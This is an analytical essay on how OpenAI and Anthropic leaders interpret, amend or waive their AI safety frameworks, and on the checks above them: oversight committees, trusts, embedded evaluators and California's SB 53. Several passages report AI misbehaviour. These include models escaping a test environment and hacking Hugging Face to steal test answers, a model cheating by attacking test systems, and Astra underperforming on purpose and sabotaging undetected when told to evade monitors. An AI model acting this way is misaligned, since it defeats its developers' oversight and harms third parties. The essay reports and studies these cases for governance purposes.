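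The missing review is therefore well documented, but who was responsible is less clear. Microsoft ran the test, and no public evidence shows that an OpenAI executive told anyone to skip the safety board. OpenAI's directors complained that nobody had informed them. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, one director heard about the test from an employee in a corridor, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a press report on a 2026 trial, describes the Indian test as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in 2023.

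A more serious allegation is that Altman made a false statement about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. Hagey reported that he told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the safety board's review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, she found that he had not said this.

Murati has since repeated the central claim under oath, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, brought against the company in 2024. The case came to trial in April 2026. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that jurors watched a recorded deposition in which Murati said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review. Tasha McCauley, a former director, also testified that Altman had wrongly cited the legal department. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former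 technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports a broader complaint from Murati, that Altman told different people opposite things. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that two former directors and an employee said they had raised concerns about safety processes.

Murati's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak, and a simple grudge is unlikely to explain it, because she supported Altman's return in 2023. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers used the testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) noted. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the jury did not have to decide what Altman had told Murati about the safety board.

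OpenAI's published account of the dismissal also differs from the directors'. In March 2024 the company summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale. The review found that the directors had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not release the full report.

If Murati's account is accurate and Altman knew that his statement was false, this was an attempt at management override in COSO's sense. It resembles the pump company's sales director telling a clerk that the credit department had cleared an order by telephone. Murati learned the truth by asking the supposed source, as the clerk could have done. But Altman may have misunderstood or misremembered legal advice, and the public evidence does not rule this out.

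### A disputed reading: GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards the framework requires for a High model include some "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use within the company. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them.

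The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the alleged failure would break the law as well as a promise. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

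OpenAI argued that the rule did not apply, rather than claiming to have the safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework was meant to require these safeguards for a High model only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

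The dispute is about how to read a table that describes the risk of each kind of model in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, in a sentence about models that could get around OpenAI's own controls. The safeguards column has no such condition. Critics read the safeguards column as written, while OpenAI reads it together with the risk column and concludes that the safeguard is unnecessary if the risk it addresses is absent.

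OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which elsewhere names long-range autonomy as a reason to require a report on misalignment safeguards. This suggests that the drafters linked the two. But a reader checking what a High model required would naturally look in the column of requirements. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have amended the sentence before the release but did not.

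Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model had not shown it. Its system card admits that the company had no robust test for this ability. Other evidence in the same document is mixed:

- OpenAI's simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", with the model solving 80% of the scenarios against about 53% for its predecessor.
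- An American government testing centre saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of work.
- Irregular, a security company, found that it solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios.

OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High cyber ability, so it assumed that it did. It also lacked a good test for long-range autonomy, but there it assumed that the model did not have the ability. The first assumption triggered safeguards against misuse by customers, which OpenAI had spent months preparing. Assuming autonomy would have triggered safeguards that, by OpenAI's own account, were not ready. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its monitoring of internal use did not protect against harm well enough for the formal report that the framework would have required.

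No public evidence shows when OpenAI adopted its reading, which would deserve more trust if it came before the model's results. OpenAI's handling of the next inconvenient case would also be informative, and one came in July. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. They reportedly worked by themselves for days, so OpenAI's own reading would seem to require the safeguards. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. In August OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the internal training and test runs in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the work it thought riskiest.

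### An amendment before a release: Anthropic, May 2025

Anthropic changed the text of its Responsible Scaling Policy before a release, as Johnston said OpenAI should have done. At the time, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It included a security standard that specified which kinds of thieves Anthropic had to protect a model's weights from.

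Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, removed from the standard's scope any insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, publicly objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

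Anthropic regarded the change as minor because it classed such employees as sophisticated insiders, and the standard already excluded the most sophisticated attackers. Greenblatt answered that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exclusion covered or which systems counted. The change is small if only a few engineers have that access, but it removes much of the protection against theft by staff if most researchers do.

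The wording and dates are on record, but the motive is an inference from the timing. Anthropic may have been fixing a clause it never meant to be so broad, which it could naturally have noticed while preparing for a release. It has not published a pre-14 May assessment of its security against the old text, which would show whether it needed the change to pass.

Whether a company amends a commitment or waives it affects what the public learns. If Anthropic had waived the clause for Opus 4, the record would have shown that its security fell short of the standard in one respect, and why. After the amendment, the company could truthfully say that it met the standard. The amendment also applied to every later model, whereas a waiver would have covered only Opus 4 and left the old standard as the goal.

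Anthropic was cautious, however, in using ASL-3 safeguards at all. It had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out that it did.

### An open rewrite: Anthropic's Version 3.0, February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed much more, and the company announced it with a long explanation. Readers had widely understood the earlier policy as promising a pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund compare the old and new texts in detail in their analysis for GovAI.

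| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | No training or release without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | High safeguards, which Anthropic could lower if a rival reached the same level without equivalent ones | Lower safeguards, which Anthropic will raise if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead |
| Protection of weights from state-level thieves | Anthropic's commitment at higher ability levels | Recommendation to the whole industry |
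| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No threshold at this level |
| Reporting | Reports tied to particular thresholds or models | Overall Risk Reports every three to six months, plus a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. The change affects what it must do for more capable models.

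#### The case for the change

According to Anthropic, the policy's thresholds were originally meant to push the company to build safeguards, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and create moments when governments would see the danger and act. Anthropic reported that the pressure worked internally, leading it to develop filters that block dangerous requests about weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

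The thresholds did not create agreement about risk. Models came close to them without clearly crossing them. Anthropic's example is biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. The company can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that it is high. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials with volunteers, finish only after stronger models have come out. Government action has also been slow. Some of the safeguards that the old policy foresaw may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a study in which the research organisation RAND calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

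Anthropic cites these difficulties and argues that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. It concludes that a company should commit on its own only to what makes sense whatever its rivals do, and should say separately what the whole industry ought to do.

The argument assumes that rivals and governments would not react to a pause. Williams and Freund think both might, because a pause would credibly signal that Anthropic believes its own warnings, and could prompt the joint action it says is missing. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not have the same effect. They add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

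#### Does a promise bind if its maker can rewrite it?

Critics object more to Anthropic's ability to act on this reasoning than to the reasoning itself. A commitment to pause matters only when the company would prefer to continue. If its leaders can remove the commitment at that point, the company would only ever have paused when they thought it a good idea, and the written threshold added nothing. Some say that Anthropic employees repeatedly assured them the policy was binding, and that people relied on this, for example when deciding whether to work there. On this view, calling the policy a living document does not answer the objection, because readers expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards, not to remove the duty to stop.

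Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, has replied that people should expect an entirely new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He says he had always hoped that voluntary commitments would lead to regulation, and had written about escape clauses for cases where others did not follow. The policy had such a clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund accept that this clause made the promise conditional, but say that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

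They nevertheless defend the change on balance, after comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own reasoning would have been harmful. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to claim, even falsely, that it added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and offered more transparency in exchange. They prefer the third option because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitment and leave out the reports.

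Anthropic could also have kept the promise and the escape clause but let somebody outside the company decide whether the clause applied. The company is tempted to understate risk because it wants to continue and also judges whether it may. Williams and Freund suggest the milder measure of requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

The critics make a strong case that the old policy did not bind Anthropic, but they do not show that it had no effect. Anthropic built safeguards that it might otherwise have delayed, and when it rewrote the policy it had to explain the change publicly and lost some people's trust. The prospect of these consequences was evidently not enough to make Anthropic keep this promise, but it might deter a company from changes that it would find harder to justify.

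In the same month, Anthropic conceded that it could rule out the entry-level researcher threshold only by subjective judgement. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to argue that the company had reduced the risks. Williams and Freund note that the new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground, and Anthropic said it wanted to revise the policy before it reached the higher levels. COSO's definition of override does not fit a change that a company announces, explains and puts through its normal procedure, but the old threshold still restrained Anthropic least when it was about to matter.

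### The Critical level: GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026

OpenAI kept its promise to halt in its text and then had to apply it. Its framework reserves the Critical level for dangers without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
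- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The framework also requires enough safeguards during development to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It contains no Critical standard, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

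Nolan's July 2026 article in Fortune quotes critics, including Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who thought the July attack on Hugging Face had already triggered the halt. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition, but said it was conducting a review. Johnston acknowledged that the wording leaves room for argument, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws the models exploited covered "all severity levels". The second route to Critical seems closer to what happened, but it depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-protected target and whether the method was new.

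Astra, which OpenAI says was not involved in that attack, came next.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position on Astra | What stopped and what continued |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | No public finding | A two-week pause in some training of the newest models, including Astra |
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical ability | Astra work that missed new security controls stopped, and the rest continued |
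| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Some Astra work ran under the strictest controls; much of it, and the largest planned training run, stayed on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | OpenAI restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | OpenAI still held back some small experimental runs |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra | Access to its strongest cyber abilities stays limited |

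The training was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI announced the first doubts about Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), described the pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and reported the finding of 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had strong evidence for that finding. In tests by experts, Astra took control of a computer through a well-protected web browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

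#### Did OpenAI meet the standard, waive it or change it?

OpenAI says it met the standard. *Path to Astra* comes closest to defining it. Under its requirements, safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to develop exploits or carry out attacks, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. Neither requirement is quantified. OpenAI published them on the day it announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, although it had described some of the underlying security controls in August.

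Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model's own refusals, and OpenAI relies on separate filters and account checks to stop those. Because no target was stated, readers cannot tell whether this is robust prevention.

The results on misbehaviour by the model itself are also mixed. OpenAI built a simulated test with very hard or impossible tasks, in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI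 stresses that Astra did this under instruction and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring about the model's normal behaviour, but the standard also requires detection as a second line of defence.

Whether OpenAI needed a waiver depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal finding on 1 September, OpenAI could say that no halt was needed because the required standards already existed. If it began on 7 August, when the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a literal reading would have stopped all further development of the model until the standards were ready. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. It had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule out High ability, and the same approach would favour the earlier date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*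 (2026) described the August slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that the August controls were the Critical standard, or the first part of it, so work that satisfied them could continue. Developers also need to run a model to test its safeguards, so a complete halt could be impractical. But the company has not publicly given this reading of the clause. It announced no waiver and did not say that it was relying on a rival's conduct, which another clause of the framework allows under certain conditions.

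OpenAI also did not visibly change the rule before the release. Axios reported on 18 August that the company was still working on a rewrite, and the September announcement cites the existing thresholds and no new version. OpenAI had expected, though not promised, to make an update before reaching Critical, and it apparently had not done so. The evidence best supports the conclusion that OpenAI's leaders judged they had met a standard the company itself had written over the preceding weeks. This is not an evident breach, because the framework lets the company define the Critical standard and decide when a model has met it. But it is not a strong test of the safeguards either, because the public cannot see a complete standard dated before the results.

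#### Evidence that leaders held back

OpenAI's pauses count against the view that its leaders simply use their discretion to release models sooner. The two-week pause came before any finding that Astra might be Critical, so on OpenAI's reading the framework did not require it. The company said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays". It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also accepted that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate customers, including some whose work was unrelated to security.

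Besides delaying the model it was about to release, OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks while it set stricter safety and security requirements for the environments where they take place.

Altman explained the August slowdown by saying OpenAI had always promised to act "if we felt" that models' abilities were advancing faster than safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's statement that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Altman's phrase describes the control accurately, since OpenAI's leaders slowed down when they thought it necessary and resumed when they thought it safe. The written threshold seems to have prompted these decisions without determining them.

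### What the cases have in common

In three of these cases, leaders were cautious about what a model might be able to do but more lenient about the requirements this triggered. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof, then read the list of required safeguards narrowly. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, eight days after narrowing the security standard. OpenAI announced early that Astra might be Critical, then decided for itself what a Critical model required. A reviewer who checked only whether the danger levels were right would have found little to criticise.

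These three cases, from two companies, are a small, non-random sample. Watchdogs complain when a doubtful reading of a commitment leads to a release, but have no reason to publicise a doubtful reading that delays one. Open changes are also much easier to find than concealed ones. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but the evidence about GPT-4 Turbo became public only because Altman's colleagues fell out with him and one of OpenAI's founders sued. Other developers may not have faced similar allegations because their leaders behave better, or only because fewer people have been able to look.

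None of the cases proves an illegitimate purpose. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation comes closest to override, and it depends on what Altman knew when he spoke to Murati. In the others, the companies published the main facts themselves, whereas WorldCom's executives altered the records. But the companies published little evidence from before each decision that would show when OpenAI settled on its reading, how Anthropic's security measured up to the old text, or what standard OpenAI had set for Astra before it saw the results.

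## Which checks stand above leadership at AI developers, and what does the law require?

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, leaders mostly judged for themselves whether they had followed the rules. A body above them can restrain that judgement only if it can get the facts without relying on them, stop a decision, and stay in place when they are unhappy with it. Enron's directors could refuse a waiver, but they got their facts from the executives who wanted it.

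Checks also differ in what they can catch. A body that approves waivers may never hear that leadership has reinterpreted a rule. A compliance review does little to catch an amendment, because the company then complies with the new text.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board announced this committee in May 2024. OpenAI (2025) said it could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter includes a public purpose, and kept it under nonprofit control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change and agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of promises.

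Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore block a release when OpenAI's leaders waive a requirement or interpret it narrowly. They interpreted one narrowly for GPT-5.3-Codex, and in such a case the committee can refuse without first disputing their interpretation. Amending the Preparedness Framework is arguably an action on safety too, which would give the committee the right to approve amendments. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the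 public.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk trial in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays twice and that its requests for information had held up other models. He reported no pushback. His testimony is better evidence of the committee's power than any clause, although the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why.

The committee's weak point is its access to information. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same papers as its members, but managers prepare most of them. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. On 27 June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it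 "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later, after a repair, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew. If it did not, it had no chance to use its power to intervene while the attack was still preventable.

The nonprofit's board defines the committee's authority and can change it, after giving California advance notice of any material change. In September 2026 everyone on that board except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the board of the company the committee restrains. The attorneys general had anticipated this overlap. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only the nonprofit. By September OpenAI had not named the second such director. It had appointed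 two new directors, but to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety questions. This legally bars them from acting on most of the motives that COSO lists for override. A director who approved a risky release to help a share sale would breach the charter, but proving her purpose would be as hard as it is in accounting.

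### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who can choose some of the company's directors and, under the original plan, eventually a majority. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could abolish the trust, although executives cannot do so by themselves.

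The trustees get regular briefings. After each Risk Report, they also receive the full text and the staff feedback that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer saw before approving it. This feedback is useful because it comes from people below the two decision-makers. The AICPA similarly advises audit committees to listen to managers below the top. But the feedback reaches the trust through those two officials, and only after they have decided. The trust's right to request an outside review gives it a second source of information.

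Anthropic needs the trust's approval, along with the board's, only when marginal-risk reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The trust's power to refuse therefore depends on what counts as "major". Suppose staff draft a report arguing that a model's benefits justify its risks, and add that three rivals already sell something similar. If they call the rivals a supporting point, the two officials can approve the report alone. If they call it a major point, the trust can refuse. People who want approval have a reason to call it a supporting point. The trustees could object when they read the report, but by then the model may be in use.

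The trust's role in other departures is mainly to be informed. It may learn of a relaxed safeguard from the next Risk Report, and of a new interpretation only if somebody mentions it. The board must consult the trust on amendments but does not need its agreement, although directors the trust chose will vote on them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have fewer checks above management. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on councils inside Google and Google DeepMind to review how it worked. The councils' members may be knowledgeable, but they are colleagues of the people they review. Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to senior leaders. xAI's framework assigned each risk to an employee and noted that staff could go to government agencies with concerns about imminent threats.

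As written, none of these documents guaranteed a vote to anyone outside management. All three companies have boards above management, but a few shareholders control those boards. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds most of its votes. Google's two founders together hold a majority of the votes at its parent, Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls xAI. At Meta, Zuckerberg could vote out a director who blocked a release he wanted. Independent directors can still ask questions and resign publicly.

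### Checks inside the company

Companies commonly use internal audit to address this problem, and Jonas Schuett proposed it for AI developers in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023). The auditors would test whether risk management works and report to the board instead of to senior managers. They could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that an internal audit department adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on its staff's ability to recognise bad practice. Finding capable staff may be the hardest part, because few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and the companies already employ many of those who understand the models.

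Few developers appear to have followed his advice. In its policy, Anthropic promises a regular "internal review" of the policy's implementation but doesn't specify who conducts it or whether they report to the board. Alphabet and Microsoft have internal audit departments, but neither company has made clear how much their work covers decisions under its safety framework.

An internal auditor with full access could do at an AI developer what the pump company's auditors did with the exceptions register. She could take every release in a year, compare the safeguards in place with those the framework required, and ask who had approved each difference. This would uncover unrecorded waivers, but it would uncover reinterpretations only if she also asked how staff had understood each rule before the results came in.

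Staff reports give the board another source of information. Anthropic commits to investigating each report of possible noncompliance, documenting its findings and updating the board every quarter, even on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach with a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. This is better than a hotline where managers can quietly close complaints. The policy sends complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to a board member, but it has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive. The channel also covers only noncompliance. An employee who thinks the officer is interpreting the policy in a self-serving way would have to argue that this amounts to a breach, and the officer makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

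At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, which makes a false report harder to sustain. At WorldCom, the staff who made the false entries seldom saw how the company presented them to the board. An Anthropic engineer who knows that a monitoring system was off for a month can check whether the report mentions it. She cannot stop the decision, but she can use the reporting channel or speak outside the company. Anthropic's policy forbids contract terms that would keep her from raising safety concerns publicly.

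Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than its own commitments. It recommends that, once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate research, developers have controls that stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round internal limits on how they use the models. This recommendation covers misuse of the models, for instance to build a weapon, but not a decision to release a model with weak safeguards.

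Its own plan at that threshold is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. Whether this could restrain a chief executive depends on who can read or alter the logs, or turn off the logging. At WorldCom, the controller kept internal auditors out of part of the ledger with a single request.

### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside organisations mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss much of the danger, because a model may cause harm inside the company long before release and because the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, concluded that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident.

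On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this by giving evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had started by late November.

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture | First embedded evaluator, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work |
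| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like access; METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Evaluation | Terms not announced in detail |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
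| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with published findings |

Anthropic's choice of Accenture drew criticism because the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. The same concern has long existed in auditing, since a firm that earns more from consulting than from the audit has a reason not to upset the client. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold the company's shares. METR, a nonprofit, meets that standard more easily than Accenture.

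OpenAI gives its assessors more access than outsiders used to get, including to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". OpenAI selects which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable.

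Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

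The staff restriction is the most serious limit on detecting override. A list of approved contacts lets managers choose whom evaluators meet, when evaluators most need unplanned contact with employees who have something awkward to report. Shortly before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence does not settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals may have reduced what evaluators can learn, whatever the reason for them.

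No announced arrangement lets an evaluator stop a release. Evaluators' power comes from publishing their findings, and OpenAI's right to limit what evidence they publish could weaken it. Apollo Research has partly protected itself by securing the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what it could not check. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The companies also choose the evaluators and can decline to renew a pilot.

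What outside assessors examine matters as much as the access they get. OpenAI's four assessors are studying its models, tests and monitoring. They might notice that a promised safeguard is missing and so discover that it was waived, but none has been publicly assigned to examine how leaders interpret the Preparedness Framework or why they change it. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because METR reviews the Risk Reports in which the company justifies its decisions.

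Anthropic's policy sets firmer terms for outside review, which is compulsory when a Risk Report is significantly redacted. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see nearly everything and are allowed to criticise Anthropic's conduct. However, they get the report up to a week after the board and trust do and have 30 days to comment, so the chief executive decides first. The yearly compliance review happens even later, but it could expose an unrecorded waiver.

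### California's SB 53

All of these checks exist because a company agreed to them. SB 53 adds one that the company cannot remove. It requires developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's thresholds, safeguards and internal governance, and how it decides to update the document.

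The law treats the three kinds of departure differently. Waiving a rule in the framework breaks the law, even if the company discloses the waiver. Amending the framework is legal if the company publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Reinterpreting a rule may break the law, because a court could reject the company's reading. However, the ban on false or misleading statements about compliance exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An executive with a plausible interpretation could rely on that exemption for what she said, but it would not by itself excuse a failure to comply.

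A company can also limit the law's reach by choosing which document is its legal framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose. Not For Private Gain compared it with the Preparedness Framework and found it weaker:

- It has no duty to halt development at the Critical level.
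- It says that the company "may" seek outside input, where the older document commits it to work with third parties.
- It largely covers models released to the public, while the older document also covers internal use.
- It does not give the Safety Advisory Group the same responsibilities.

If the comparison is right, OpenAI could waive its promise to halt without breaking the framework that SB 53 penalties depend on. The campaigners want stronger rules, so they have reason to stress the gap, but anyone can check the comparison by reading the two documents.

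Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company under the full duties. A long breach could cost several million dollars (Fortune, 2026), which is still little for a company with billions in sales. Publicity and the risk of a wider investigation probably deter companies more than the fine does.

The whistleblower rules address override more directly. Large developers must give staff who work on severe risks an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. This exception covers complaints about the chief executive, a case that Anthropic's policy leaves open.

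SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues with power to act. The list does not include private evaluators, so an employee who reports to METR or Apollo may have weaker protection than one who reports to the state.

### The California lawsuit against OpenAI

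On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company and its nonprofit over the Hugging Face attack. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control but failed to follow its own internal policies. This theory could also cover promises outside the SB 53 framework, because a company can mislead the public about any policy it advertises.

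California wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has been open about the incident. No court has ruled on the allegations.

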